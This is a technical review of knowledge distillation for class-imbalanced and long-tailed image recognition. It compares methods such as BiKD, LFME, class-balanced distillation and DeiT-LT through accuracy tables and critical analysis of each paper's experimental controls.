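Experiments outside distillation suggest that it helps to give the weight network the class size as well as the loss. *CMW-Net* (Shu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) sorted classes into three bands by number of training images and let the weight network learn a different curve for each band. Compared with using the loss alone, this cut the error rate at an imbalance factor of 100 from 58.39 to 55.25 per cent on CIFAR-100-LT and from 26.43 to 21.15 per cent on CIFAR-10-LT. The learned weights were higher for small classes, much as in a fixed scheme.

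The difference was far larger when some classes had unreliable labels and others did not. On CIFAR-10, with 60 per cent of labels changed to those of similar classes, unweighted training reached 69.69 per cent accuracy. The loss-only network did slightly worse, at 68.55 per cent, while the network with class sizes reached 91.28 per cent. The wrong labels were concentrated in certain classes and made them larger, so the size of a class indicated how reliable its labels were, which may not be true of real data.

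Hu and colleagues' network takes as input the full predictions of the teacher and student, the label, the teacher's average prediction for the class, and the differences between them. On CIFAR-100 this comes to 900 numbers per image, compared with two for BiKD. The network could learn to give the teacher less weight on a particular class, but with so many inputs it could also overfit a small validation set. On balanced CIFAR-100, it beat Lukasik and colleagues' AdaAlpha by 0.76 points with one pair of ResNets. There is no comparable result for long-tailed data. Two of the other datasets, on cyber-attacks and advertisement clicks, are imbalanced, but Hu and colleagues repeated examples of the smaller class until the classes were equal before training.

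### What weights does BiKD learn?

Nguyen and colleagues plotted the final weights against the two losses for CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 50. Images with low losses had low weights for both terms, and images with high losses tended to have high weights for both. The researchers interpreted the low-loss images as easy and mostly from head classes, and the high-loss images as typical of tail classes. They concluded that the student concentrates on hard tail images. However, the plot doesn't show the images' classes, so it doesn't establish that the high-loss images come from rare classes.

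The learned rule also tends to raise the soft weight on images where the teacher's loss is high, meaning those the teacher gets wrong or is unsure about. One might not expect this from a method meant to guard against a biased teacher. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues on balanced CIFAR-100, low values of $\alpha$ worked best on images that the teacher had misclassified, however much the student disagreed with it. BiKD's hard weight rises on such images too, so the label may still dominate. But the weights seem to reflect mainly how important an image is, and much less how far to trust the teacher.

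Nguyen and colleagues describe a companion plot as showing 50,000 training samples, but the long-tailed dataset has only about 12,600, and 50,000 is the size of the full balanced CIFAR-100. The students can't have trained on the full set, because without a teacher they reached 48 per cent accuracy on the long-tailed data and 72 per cent on the balanced data. The number may be a slip, but if the plot does cover all 50,000 images, neither model trained on about three quarters of them.

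That would explain why, oddly, the plot shows high losses on many images for the teacher but on only a few for the much smaller student. A large network usually fits its own training images more closely than a small one does, but on new images it can easily have the higher loss because it is often confidently wrong. Nguyen and colleagues instead interpret the plot as showing that the student learns more stably than the teacher, and say this is why the student ends up more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the student beat the teacher by 0.25 and 0.35 points at imbalance factors of 50 and 100, but not at a factor of 10 or on balanced data.

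### How accurate are BiKD's students?

The next table gives overall accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for a ResNet32×4 teacher and a ResNet8×4 student. LFME trains several teachers on less imbalanced parts of the data, and CCKD matches the teacher's and student's predictions class by class.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT, 10 | 50 | 100 | CIFAR-100-LT, 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
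| Ordinary distillation | 87.46 | 77.27 | 70.11 | 59.38 | 47.87 | 42.91 |
| Zhou's weights | 87.50 | 76.87 | 68.53 | 61.56 | 47.20 | 42.26 |
| RW-KD | 88.08 | 78.97 | 72.78 | 61.38 | 47.26 | 42.83 |
| CCKD | 87.61 | 79.74 | 73.82 | 62.11 | 48.86 | 44.92 |
| LFME | 88.07 | 80.28 | 74.04 | 61.51 | 49.29 | 45.18 |
| DiVE | 88.20 | 80.79 | 74.83 | 61.93 | 51.01 | 44.76 |
| Balanced Knowledge Distillation | 87.03 | 81.67 | 77.73 | 62.38 | 50.71 | 46.07 |
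| BiKD | 88.85 | 82.45 | 75.91 | 64.69 | 51.84 | 46.23 |

BiKD has the highest figure in five of the six columns. On CIFAR-10-LT at a factor of 100, it trails Balanced Knowledge Distillation by 1.82 points and falls short of its own teacher, which scored 77.23 per cent. On CIFAR-100-LT at the same factor, it leads by 0.16 points, or 16 of the 10,000 test images. Nguyen and colleagues count this among "consistent gains" over Balanced Knowledge Distillation, but a gap this small could easily come from chance, and they don't report how much the three runs varied.

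BiKD's lead over Balanced Knowledge Distillation shrinks as the imbalance grows. On CIFAR-100-LT it falls from 2.31 points at an imbalance factor of 10 to 1.13 at 50 and 0.16 at 100. On CIFAR-10-LT it falls from 1.82 to 0.78 and then to −1.82 at the same factors. If learned weights were especially good at correcting a teacher's class bias, the lead should grow as the bias gets worse. BiKD also beat ordinary distillation on balanced data, by 0.70 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 on CIFAR-100. Part of its benefit therefore doesn't come from correcting class imbalance, and that part may explain much of its lead when the imbalance is mild.

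On CIFAR-100-LT, RW-KD followed the same pattern as Zhou's weights, beating ordinary distillation at an imbalance factor of 10 but doing slightly worse at 50 and 100. Varying the weights from image to image is evidently not enough, possibly because RW-KD's single mixing weight can't make rare-class images count more. On CIFAR-10-LT, however, RW-KD gained 1.7 points at a factor of 50 and 2.7 at 100, at most about half of BiKD's gains.

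Nguyen and colleagues show accuracy on individual classes only in a confusion matrix, a grid of predicted against true classes, for CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance factor of 50. They say it shows a dramatic improvement on tail classes, which is plausible given that overall accuracy rose by 5.2 points. They don't report averages for head, medium and tail classes, so the gains on CIFAR-100-LT could have come from any of these groups.

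### Learned weights or extra balanced images?

BiKD uses 1,000 balanced validation images on each dataset. If the classes share them equally, each CIFAR-100 class has 10. At an imbalance factor of 100, the rarest class has 5 training images, and the twenty rarest classes together have 153 training images and 200 validation images. The validation images must have come from outside the long-tailed training set, because a class with 5 images can't supply 10. On CIFAR-10, each class would have 100 validation images, while the rarest class has 50 training images.

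For the rarest classes, then, the validation set has more labelled images than the training set. Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether the other students in the table could learn from these validation images. Balanced Knowledge Distillation and DiVE don't need a validation set for their weights, so in their usual form they would not have used them.

The advantage may be smaller than it looks from the counts. BiKD's student never trains directly on the validation images, which affect it only through a network with two inputs. That network can learn how much to favour high-loss images, but it can pass on very little about what a fox looks like. Even so, a rival method could benefit from 1,000 balanced images by adding them to the training set, fine-tuning the finished student on them, or using them to set the strength of its class weights.

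Shu and colleagues included one such control in their 2019 experiments, which involved no teacher. They used a balanced set of 10 images per class either to learn the weights or to fine-tune a network after plain training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-32. The class weights are those of Cui and colleagues, which don't require a balanced set.

| Dataset | Imbalance factor | Plain training | Fixed class weights | Fine-tuned on the balanced images | Learned weights |
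|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 86.39 | 87.49 | 86.42 | 87.84 |
| | 50 | 74.81 | 79.27 | 77.42 | 80.06 |
| | 100 | 70.36 | 74.57 | 71.33 | 75.21 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 10 | 55.71 | 57.99 | 57.44 | 58.46 |
| | 50 | 43.85 | 45.32 | 46.40 | 46.74 |
| | 100 | 38.32 | 39.60 | 41.83 | 42.09 |

In most of the settings tested on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT, either fine-tuning or fixed class weights did almost as well as learned weights. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, learned weights gained 3.8 points over plain training, while fine-tuning on the same balanced images gained 3.5. At a factor of 200, fine-tuning was slightly more accurate, at 38.22 per cent against 37.91. At a factor of 20, learned weights led fine-tuning by 2.3 points. On CIFAR-10-LT, learned weights clearly beat fine-tuning, but fixed class weights, which use no balanced images, were within 0.8 points of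 them at all three factors.

BiKD gained 3.3 points over ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, probably using the same number of balanced images per class as the 2019 experiments, where fine-tuning alone gained about as much. Without a similar control, BiKD's gain can't be credited to the learned weights. The comparison doesn't prove that the extra images account for the gain, because the networks were different and a distilled student might gain less from fine-tuning than a plainly trained one.

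Ren and colleagues' tests with wrong labels raise the same concern about BiKD's larger validation set for CIFAR-10. For a fair comparison, they also fine-tuned the rival models on the clean images. With 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels changed to a single class, plain training reached 59.54 per cent accuracy. Fine-tuning on 10 clean images per class raised this to 82.82 per cent, or to 85.19 per cent when they also stopped the first stage of training early. Learned weights reached 86.73 per cent. Learned weights did much better than fine-tuning when the clean set had 15 images in total, but fine-tuning caught up at around 1,000 images (100 per class), which is the size of BiKD's validation set for CIFAR-10.

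A second control in the same paper gave the training images random weights. With 40 per cent of labels changed to random classes, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.97 to 86.06 per cent, while learned weights reached 86.92. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights keep a network from fitting the wrong labels too closely. Random weights helped little in their test on imbalanced digits, so this effect probably doesn't explain BiKD's gains on long-tailed data. Shuffling BiKD's learned weights among the images would be an easy way to check, but Nguyen and colleagues report no such test.

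### Do learned weights beat Kim's fixed weights?

Neither Kim nor Nguyen and colleagues tested the other's method, but both used the same pair of networks, ResNet32×4 and ResNet8×4, which again allows a rough comparison. The table gives overall accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100.

| Model | Nguyen and colleagues (%) | Kim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 45.88 | 45.35 |
| Student, no teacher | 42.42 | 42.48 |
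| Ordinary distillation | 42.91 | 44.50 |
| Each paper's own method | 46.23 | 51.08 |

Kim's student is 4.85 points ahead of BiKD's, although Kim's method uses no balanced validation set. At a factor of 10, Kim's student leads by 2.07 points, 66.76 per cent to 64.69. Even logit adjustment without a teacher is ahead of BiKD at a factor of 100, with 48.36 per cent in Kim's experiments.

The two papers' results are not directly comparable, because Kim trained for twice as long and apparently tuned the method on the test images. Ordinary distillation also raised the student's accuracy more in Kim's experiments (2.0 points) than in those of Nguyen and colleagues (0.5 points). Compared with ordinary distillation in the same paper, Kim's method gained 6.6 points and BiKD gained 3.3.

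Another of Kim's experiments suggests that training settings strongly affect the results. Kim varied the number of class groups from 3 to 100. With 100 groups, one per class, the method closely resembles Balanced Knowledge Distillation, but it reached 50.41 per cent with these two networks, compared with 46.07 per cent for Balanced Knowledge Distillation in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Much of the difference probably comes from Kim's longer training and heavier soft loss. BiKD might improve by a similar amount under the same conditions.

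In the same experiment, three broad groups captured nearly all of the benefit that Kim could get from reweighting classes. For ResNet8×4, going from 3 groups to 10 raised accuracy only from 51.08 to 51.14 per cent. VGG8 and MobileNetV2 students each gained about one point with 20 groups, but lost most or all of that gain with 100. Weights for individual images could still help in ways that class weights can't, for example by targeting the images of a common class that the teacher gets wrong, but BiKD has little means of identifying those images from its two inputs.

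## Is it better to correct the teacher first?

A balanced teacher helps a student that trains with the ordinary soft loss, but it doesn't replace correcting the student's own loss. In the most complete test, by Wang and colleagues in 2022, correcting only the student gave higher balanced accuracy than correcting only the teacher in all five comparisons, and correcting both rarely added anything. A teacher that has learned more about the rare classes can still help, because weights on the student's loss can't supply information the teacher lacks.

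### Correcting the teacher, the student or both

Wang and colleagues trained teachers and students for each of the three goals in their first theorem (ordinary, balanced and worst-class), giving nine teacher-student combinations. The students learned from soft targets alone. The balanced models used the margin loss described earlier, with the class priors for teachers and the teacher's average probabilities for students.

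The table gives balanced accuracy (%) for the combinations that involve only the ordinary and balanced goals. The imbalance factor is 100 for the CIFAR datasets and 83 for TinyImageNet-LT. The first two rows use the runs with ten different teachers rather than the unusually bad single teacher discussed earlier.

| Dataset and student | Balanced loss, no teacher | Neither corrected | Only teacher corrected | Only student corrected | Both corrected |
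|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ResNet-56 | 79.85 | 77.39 | 79.16 | 81.97 | 81.20 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet-56 | 47.55 | 45.84 | 49.67 | 50.58 | 50.85 |
| TinyImageNet-LT, ResNet-18 | 29.19 | 26.05 | 28.76 | 30.43 | 30.41 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, ResNet-32 | – | 75.76 | 78.99 | 81.13 | 81.12 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet-32 | – | 44.33 | 47.28 | 49.21 | 46.56 |

Correcting only the teacher gave 40 to 80 per cent of the improvement that came from correcting only the student. On two of the three datasets, a balanced teacher with an ordinary student did slightly worse than a balanced network with no teacher. An ordinary teacher with a balanced student beat the network without a teacher on all three datasets, by 1.2 to 3.0 points, so the biased teacher still helped.

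Memorisation may explain why a balanced teacher isn't enough. A teacher that has memorised its training images produces soft targets almost as long-tailed as the hard labels, so the student's training still needs its own correction.

If the teacher has not memorised its images, correcting both models can overshoot. In the earlier example, the priors are 0.9 and 0.1, and a third of the images are ambiguous, with a true tail probability of 0.3. An ideal balanced teacher gives those images a tail probability of 0.79, which is already right for a balanced test set. Its average tail probability over all images is about 0.26. A balanced student divides the teacher's tail probability by 0.26 and its head probability by 0.74, then renormalises, which raises the tail probability for the ambiguous images to 0.91.

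This might explain the last row of the table, where correcting both the teacher and the student was 2.7 points worse than correcting only the student. The gap might also come from the choice of temperature, because Wang and colleagues picked the temperature that gave the highest worst-class accuracy on the validation set, not the highest balanced accuracy.

### Training for the worst class

The next table shows accuracy on the worst class, in per cent, for every combination with ResNet-56 as both teacher and student. These are the main results, in which all ten students of a given type share one teacher. A student trained for the worst class needs validation images to set its class weights. The targets on those images are the teacher's probabilities in one of the last two columns and the hard labels in the other.

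| Dataset | Teacher's goal | Teacher itself | Ordinary student | Balanced student | Worst-class student, teacher's targets | Worst-class student, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | Ordinary | 57.26 | 36.67 | 71.23 | 63.85 | 73.59 |
| | Balanced | 68.52 | 66.96 | 70.52 | 75.56 | 75.43 |
| | Worst class | 74.80 | 71.15 | 72.96 | 69.21 | 74.70 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.39 | 9.05 | 12.28 |
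| | Balanced | 3.75 | 2.39 | 7.08 | 12.52 | 11.94 |
| | Worst class | 10.33 | 7.32 | 7.19 | 10.32 | 13.18 |

The best result on CIFAR-10-LT, 75.56 per cent, came from a balanced teacher and a student trained for the worst class. A network trained for the worst class without a teacher reached 74.80 per cent, a difference of about four of the 500 test images in the class. With ten different teachers, the best score was 75.10 per cent. Ordinary and balanced teachers tied for it when the student used hard validation labels, so the balanced teacher's apparent advantage disappeared.

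Wang and colleagues conclude that a teacher's worst-class accuracy does not directly predict its student's. In the clearest case, the worst-class teacher scored 74.80 per cent on its worst class and the balanced teacher scored 68.52 per cent. Yet when the teacher's targets set the weights, their worst-class students scored 69.21 and 75.56 per cent respectively. On balanced CIFAR-100, an ordinary teacher and a worst-class teacher had similar worst-class accuracy (42.22 and 43.42 per cent), but their worst-class students reached 42.96 and 27.59 per cent.

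This conclusion doesn't hold for ordinary students, though. In both long-tailed datasets, they rank in the same order as their teachers, as expected, since they only imitate them. But a student with its own correction needs a teacher whose probabilities for each image are accurate up to one multiplier per class, as the theorems discussed earlier require. Training the teacher for its worst class may distort those probabilities.

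On CIFAR-100-LT, high worst-class accuracy came with low balanced accuracy. The worst-class students had a balanced accuracy of only 30 to 37 per cent, while the ordinary teacher with a balanced student reached 50.4, the best in the main results. (With ten teachers, the balanced teacher with a balanced student did slightly better, at 50.85 against 50.58.) The worst-class figures are also noisy, because each class has only 50 test images in this experiment, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points.

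Two combinations with a worst-class teacher gave a better compromise. Ordinary students of worst-class teachers reached 9.17 per cent on the worst class and 48.55 per cent balanced accuracy, averaged over ten teachers. In the main results, AdaMargin students of a worst-class teacher reached 12.46 per cent on the worst class and 42.90 per cent balanced accuracy. With an ordinary teacher, AdaMargin students reached only zero and 31.26 per cent. AdaMargin therefore depends heavily on a corrected teacher, which makes sense because its loss divides by the teacher's estimated reliability on each class.

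### Should the teacher label the validation images?

If the teacher's probabilities are used as validation targets, a student that repeats the teacher's mistakes on foxes appears to do well on that class, so the loss weight for foxes doesn't rise as it should. Using hard labels for validation avoids this problem.

The results mostly favour hard labels. On CIFAR-10-LT, hard labels raised worst-class accuracy from 63.85 to 73.59 per cent with an ordinary teacher, and from 69.21 to 74.70 per cent with a worst-class teacher. The balanced teacher's targets did as well as hard labels, but fell two points behind in the ten-teacher runs (73.09 against 75.10). On CIFAR-100-LT, hard labels gained about three points with the ordinary and worst-class teachers, but did slightly worse than the balanced teacher's targets. With ten different teachers, the gain for ordinary teachers almost disappeared.

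Teacher-labelled validation data saves less labelling than it seems to. Wang and colleagues present its success as promising because labels for rare classes are expensive, but they made the validation set from half of the original balanced test set, so a CIFAR-100-LT class with five training images had 50 validation images. They also used the hard labels of those images to choose the temperature in every case. Someone without labels would struggle to collect a balanced set of images.

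### Rescaling the teacher without training a student

If a balanced or worst-class student adds only class multipliers to its teacher, one could apply them to the teacher directly. Wang and colleagues tested this as a baseline. They kept the teacher fixed, multiplied its probability for each class by a number $\gamma_y$, and chose the numbers that gave the best worst-class accuracy on the validation images.

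On CIFAR-10-LT, rescaling with ten multipliers raised the ordinary teacher's worst-class accuracy from 57.26 to 74.33 per cent and its balanced accuracy from 76.27 to 78.28 per cent, with no further training. This worst-class accuracy was nearly as high as that of the best pairing of teacher and student. The balanced and worst-class teachers reached slightly lower worst-class accuracies after rescaling, 73.60 and 73.93 per cent. This suggests that the three teachers contained similar amounts of information about the hardest classes and differed mainly in their multipliers.

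Rescaling worked less well on CIFAR-100-LT. It raised the ordinary teacher's worst-class accuracy from zero to 6.28 per cent but cut balanced accuracy from 43.33 to 27.93 per cent. It did extremely well on the validation images and much worse on the test images, so the 100 multipliers had overfitted. Distilled students overfitted less, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the lower variance of soft targets.

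Rescaling also leaves the model as large as the teacher, so it isn't enough when the student has to be small. The same adjustment could be made to a finished student, but the tests covered only teachers.

### Experts on separate groups of classes

A more ambitious approach is to give the student better teachers. *Learning From Multiple Experts* (Xiang, Ding and Han, 2020), listed as LFME in the earlier comparison with BiKD, splits the classes of ImageNet-LT into head, medium and tail groups and trains a separate expert on each. The imbalance factor is 256 for the whole dataset but 12.8 within the head group and 4 within the tail group, so each expert learns from much more even data.

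Each expert teaches the student only how to divide probability among the classes in its own group. This resembles the within-group part of Kim's loss, but with a separate teacher for each group and no cross-group part. An expert's soft loss has full weight until the student reaches 60 per cent of the expert's accuracy on a validation set. The weight then falls steadily, reaching zero when the student matches the expert. If the expert's accuracy is 50 per cent, the weight starts to fall when the student reaches 30 per cent and is halved by 40 per cent. Training also starts with the easier images in each group and gradually adds the harder ones.

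The ablation on ImageNet-LT used a small ResNet-10, and all figures are percentage accuracies.

| Training | Head | Medium | Tail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40.9 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 20.9 |
| Ordinary sampling, with experts | 55.7 | 22.2 | 0.02 | 32.2 |
| Every class sampled equally | 38.8 | 32.3 | 17.0 | 32.6 |
| Equal sampling, with experts | 44.9 | 34.5 | 15.8 | 35.8 |
| Full method | 47.1 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 37.2 |

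The experts helped head classes most and slightly lowered tail accuracy. Nearly all of the tail gain came from sampling the classes equally, which needs no teacher. An expert on foxes and lynxes can teach the student to tell the two apart, but it gives the student no reason to predict either over a dog, and the ordinary hard labels still bias the student towards dogs. The full method recovered the lost tail accuracy and scored half a point higher than equal sampling alone.

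The extra computation is moderate. The three experts train on separate classes, so together they process each training image once per epoch, as a single teacher would. Training the student then requires outputs from all three.

### Keeping the teacher's features and dropping its classifier

Much of an ordinary teacher's bias is in its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. Jiang and colleagues note that retraining only that layer with balanced sampling gives large gains, which indicates that the features retain useful information about tail classes. Retraining the last layer is also the way to correct a teacher that takes the least computation. *Distilling Long-tailed Datasets* (2024), which is about synthesizing small training sets, uses this method for teachers whose confidence was as high as 0.97 on a head class and only 0.38 on a tail class.

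Iscen, Araujo and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Balanced Distillation for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, go further and discard the teacher's classifier. They train the teacher with ordinary sampling, then train a new student from scratch, sampling every class equally. The student learns to classify from the hard labels and matches only the teacher's features, through a loss that falls as the angle between the two feature vectors shrinks. On the ImageNet-LT validation set, matching features beat matching the teacher's probabilities at every temperature they tried, and also beat matching both.

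They also use four teachers at once, all trained with ordinary sampling. The teachers differ only in their random starting points and in how the training images are altered. The results below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT, in per cent.

| Model | Head | Medium | Tail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6 | 40.4 | 13.0 | 46.7 |
| Ordinary training, last layer retrained | 62.9 | 46.0 | 25.7 | 49.8 |
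| Student of one teacher | 65.2 | 48.0 | 25.9 | 51.6 |
| Four teachers, outputs averaged | 71.6 | 44.4 | 13.8 | 50.7 |
| Student of four teachers | 68.5 | 52.7 | 29.2 | 55.6 |

With one teacher, the student matched the retrained network on tail classes and mainly recovered accuracy on head classes, as in the DiVE results. With four teachers, the student had more than twice their combined tail accuracy, even though none of them was corrected for class imbalance. Biased teachers can evidently be very useful if the student copies their features and gets its classifier from another source.

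Using one teacher roughly doubles the training, and using four means training five networks, although only the student is deployed. Training an ordinary network for twice as long raised its accuracy only from 46.7 to 47.1 per cent, so more training alone doesn't explain the one-teacher gain. Iscen and colleagues don't report the equivalent comparison for four teachers, which would be an ordinary network trained for five times as long.

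A further experiment shows how much of the problem is missing knowledge. A ResNet-50 was trained on the full, roughly balanced ImageNet, and then only its last layer was retrained on ImageNet-LT with equal sampling. It reached 73.5 per cent accuracy, almost 18 points above the student of four teachers. In the second stage the rare classes had as few labels as before, so the gap comes from features that the student had not learned from the long-tailed images alone.

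### Teachers with outside knowledge

A teacher pre-trained on a large outside dataset may supply such features. Li, Li and colleagues use one in *Enhancing Class-Imbalanced Learning with Pre-Trained Guidance through Class-Conditional Knowledge Distillation* (2024). Their method, CCKD, passes the student the teacher's distribution of images within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, which leaves out how common the class is. An extended version also distils on a class-balanced dataset made by mixing images, and trains the student to match the teacher's features on all the data.

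They report an average accuracy gain of 7.4 per cent over various imbalanced datasets. When Nguyen and colleagues later tested CCKD on the long-tailed CIFAR datasets, it beat ordinary distillation by 2.0 to 3.7 points at an imbalance factor of 100. The pre-trained teacher's outside knowledge may account for part of the larger, 7.4 per cent gain. Using such a teacher also means training or obtaining a large model whose data are relevant to the rare classes, and accuracy tables leave out that effort.

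An outside teacher may need adapting before it trains the student. *Long-Tailed Recognition on Binary Networks by Calibrating A Pre-trained Model* (2024) fits a pre-trained model to the long-tailed data, then uses it to teach a compact network with binary weights. Fitting the teacher to that data could bring back some of the class bias that an outside teacher was supposed to avoid.

### Showing the teacher unfamiliar images

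*DeiT-LT* (Rangwani, Mondal et al., 2024) addresses the problem of memorised training images. The student is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches and usually needs a lot of data. The teacher is a small ResNet-32, trained with a loss that favours rare classes and a method that seeks solutions robust to small changes in the network's parameters.

The student has two outputs. One learns from the hard labels and becomes better on head classes, while the other learns from the teacher's top-ranked class and becomes better on tail classes. The final prediction is their average. *Self Supervision to Distillation for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) similarly uses separate classifiers for the hard labels and the soft targets, so one output doesn't have to fit both.

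Late in training, Rangwani and colleagues divide the loss on the second output by the effective size of the class that the teacher predicts. If dogs are common and foxes are rare, a fox picture that the teacher mistakes for a dog therefore counts much less than one it classifies correctly. This reduces the influence of errors towards common classes without using the label.

The images given to the teacher matter a great deal. In each row of the next table, the student receives heavily altered images from CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance factor of 100.

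| Images shown to the ResNet-32 teacher | Teacher's accuracy on them (%) | Student's test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly altered | 97.2 | 54.2 |
| Heavily altered | 71.9 | 69.6 |
| Heavily altered and blended in pairs | 56.6 | 79.4 |

The teacher's answers on lightly altered images were almost the same as the labels, so the student learned little more from them than from the labels. On heavily altered images the teacher was wrong far more often, yet the student gained 15 points. Rangwani and colleagues argue that the errors reveal how the teacher processes images. The last row is harder to interpret because the student's images were also blended, and blending can improve a classifier without a teacher.

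The small teacher also shortened training, which took 19.0 hours in total, compared with 33.3 hours for a much larger teacher whose student reached only 70.2 per cent.

### Does a teacher's correction survive distillation?

Most of a corrected teacher's advantage on rare classes passes to its students. In the ten-teacher runs on CIFAR-10-LT, a balanced teacher was 11.3 points better than an ordinary network on the worst class, and its ordinary students kept 8.9 points of that advantage. The worst-class teacher's advantage was 17.5 points, of which its students kept 12.5. These students were as large as their teachers, which may have made copying easier.

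In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) studied the effect of size much more broadly, but for spurious correlations, not rare classes. A spurious correlation is a misleading cue, such as the water background in most photographs of water birds. A common class can still contain a group that such a cue makes hard to classify, like water birds on land, so a single weight per class would not fix the problem. The findings are at best indirect evidence about long-tailed data.

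They tested ordinary training and eight methods for reducing reliance on such cues, on two image and two text datasets. The models came from four families, each in five sizes. For every method, they compared the student with its teacher and with a model of the same size trained by the same method without distillation. They measured performance on familiar data and on difficult cases where the cue misleads. For images, the difficult cases were the group on which the model did worst.

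The teacher's robustness transferred best when the two models were close in size and worst to the smallest students. A larger teacher often made the transfer worse. When the smallest student was trained the ordinary way, using the next larger teacher widened the gap between familiar and difficult cases from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

Compared with training without a teacher, distillation generally improved performance on familiar data. On text, it left performance on difficult cases almost unchanged, so the gap widened only because performance on familiar data improved. On images, however, distillation from the second-largest teachers lowered accuracy on the worst group by an average of 7.5 points for the smallest students and 2.3 points for students the same size as the teacher. With the largest teachers, accuracy on that group fell by an average of 1.9 points for the smallest students and rose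 by 0.5 points for same-size students, so there was no steady trend with teacher size.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a student may amplify any bias left in a partly corrected teacher, and they tried three remedies. On difficult cases, students trailed their teachers by 7.3 points on average. Better training data, which for images meant equally represented groups, cut this to 5.4 points. Distilling in steps through intermediate sizes cut it to 5.9, and starting the student from the teacher's weights cut it to 6.5. They also report that the teacher's and student's gaps between familiar and difficult cases differed by 12.7 points. That figure can't be right if the averages cover the same models, because the differences between teacher and student, 5.1 points on familiar cases and 7.3 on difficult ones, add up to only 12.4.

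## Does the student recognise rare classes better, or only predict them more often?

Distilled students can do both, but most papers on long-tailed distillation don't report enough to show how much each contributes to a gain. Accuracy on a rare class usually rises when a student predicts that class more often, even if the student is no better at distinguishing it from other classes. In a 2026 pedestrian detection experiment that measured the two effects separately, distillation mainly changed how often the student predicted the rare class. In an older study of long-tailed image data, a weighted form of distillation also improved recognition.

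### More foxes caught with the same ranking

Recall, which earlier sections called accuracy on the class, is the share of a class's examples that a model identifies. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct. Suppose a student classifies images of three foxes and seven dogs. Its five highest fox probabilities are 0.60 for a fox, 0.45 for a dog, 0.40 for a fox, 0.30 for a dog and 0.20 for a fox. The other five dogs are all below 0.15.

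| Threshold for answering "fox" | Recall on foxes | Precision on foxes | Dogs classified correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 7 of 7 | 67% |
| 0.35 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 7 | 76% |
| 0.18 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 7 | 86% |

Lowering the threshold triples recall and adds 19 points to balanced accuracy, but the student's probabilities are the same in every row because only the threshold changes.

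PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, depends only on the ranking, which changing the threshold does not affect. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each fox in the list, which here gives $(1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 = 0.76$. If the student learned to rank the second fox above the first dog, its discrimination would improve and PR-AUC would rise to 0.87.

Logit adjustment adds a constant to each class's score, which is the equivalent of moving a threshold when there are many classes. In *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023), strengthening the adjustment raised accuracy on tail classes but lowered it on head and medium classes. Like class weights, these constants can't correct errors that vary from image to image, and *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) proves this limit for the ranking of classes.

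### Listening for pedestrians

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection*, trained a student to detect pedestrians from sound alone, using a teacher that processed video of the same scene. (Yonghyun Kim, the first author, is not the Kim who devised Long-Tailed Knowledge Distillation.) The data came from five outdoor recording sessions, and a pedestrian was within six metres of the recorder in 8.5 per cent of the seconds recorded. They tested on each session in turn after training on the other four.

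The baseline had no teacher but already corrected for class imbalance. Its training batches contained equal numbers of the two classes on average, and its hard loss gave pedestrians 3.28 times the weight of the other class. The table compares this baseline with ten forms of distillation. All figures except PR-AUC are percentages.

| Training | Recall on pedestrians | Accuracy when no pedestrian is present | Balanced accuracy | PR-AUC |
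|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 82.3 | 63.5 | 72.9 | 0.328 |
| Ordinary distillation | 76.4 | 70.8 | 73.6 | 0.332 |
| Soft loss at weight 0.3 | 77.2 | 70.3 | 73.8 | 0.326 |
| Soft loss scaled by its running average | 78.7 | 68.5 | 73.6 | 0.324 |
| With logit adjustment | 89.0 | 53.7 | 71.3 | 0.333 |
| With extra weight on hard examples | 81.4 | 65.2 | 73.3 | 0.329 |
| Matching features by angle | 79.8 | 67.4 | 73.6 | 0.327 |
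| Matching features by contrast | 82.0 | 64.4 | 73.2 | 0.329 |
| Matching relations between examples | 80.1 | 67.3 | 73.7 | 0.327 |
| Gated distillation | 74.7 | 72.6 | 73.7 | 0.330 |
| Gated, with feature matching | 74.3 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 0.331 |

Recall varies by almost 15 points across the table, while PR-AUC varies by less than 0.01. About 85 of every 1,000 seconds contain a pedestrian. The baseline detects 70 of them and raises 334 false alarms, while ordinary distillation detects 65 and raises 267.

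Kim and colleagues tested how much of this a threshold change could reproduce by moving the baseline's threshold until its false-alarm rate matched the distilled student's. The baseline's recall then fell to 74.9 per cent, compared with 76.4 for the distilled student, so distillation did improve discrimination, but by only about 1.5 points of recall. The 0.7-point gain in balanced accuracy also seems real, because the baseline's balanced accuracy barely changed as its threshold moved over this range.

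Distillation also improved calibration, mostly by reducing a general overestimate. The average predicted probability of a pedestrian fell from 0.45 to 0.40, still far above the true rate of 0.085. The calibration error fell from 0.366 to 0.316, in both cases almost exactly the gap between the average prediction and the true rate. Resolution, which measures how well the predictions separate seconds with different pedestrian rates, stayed at 0.011.

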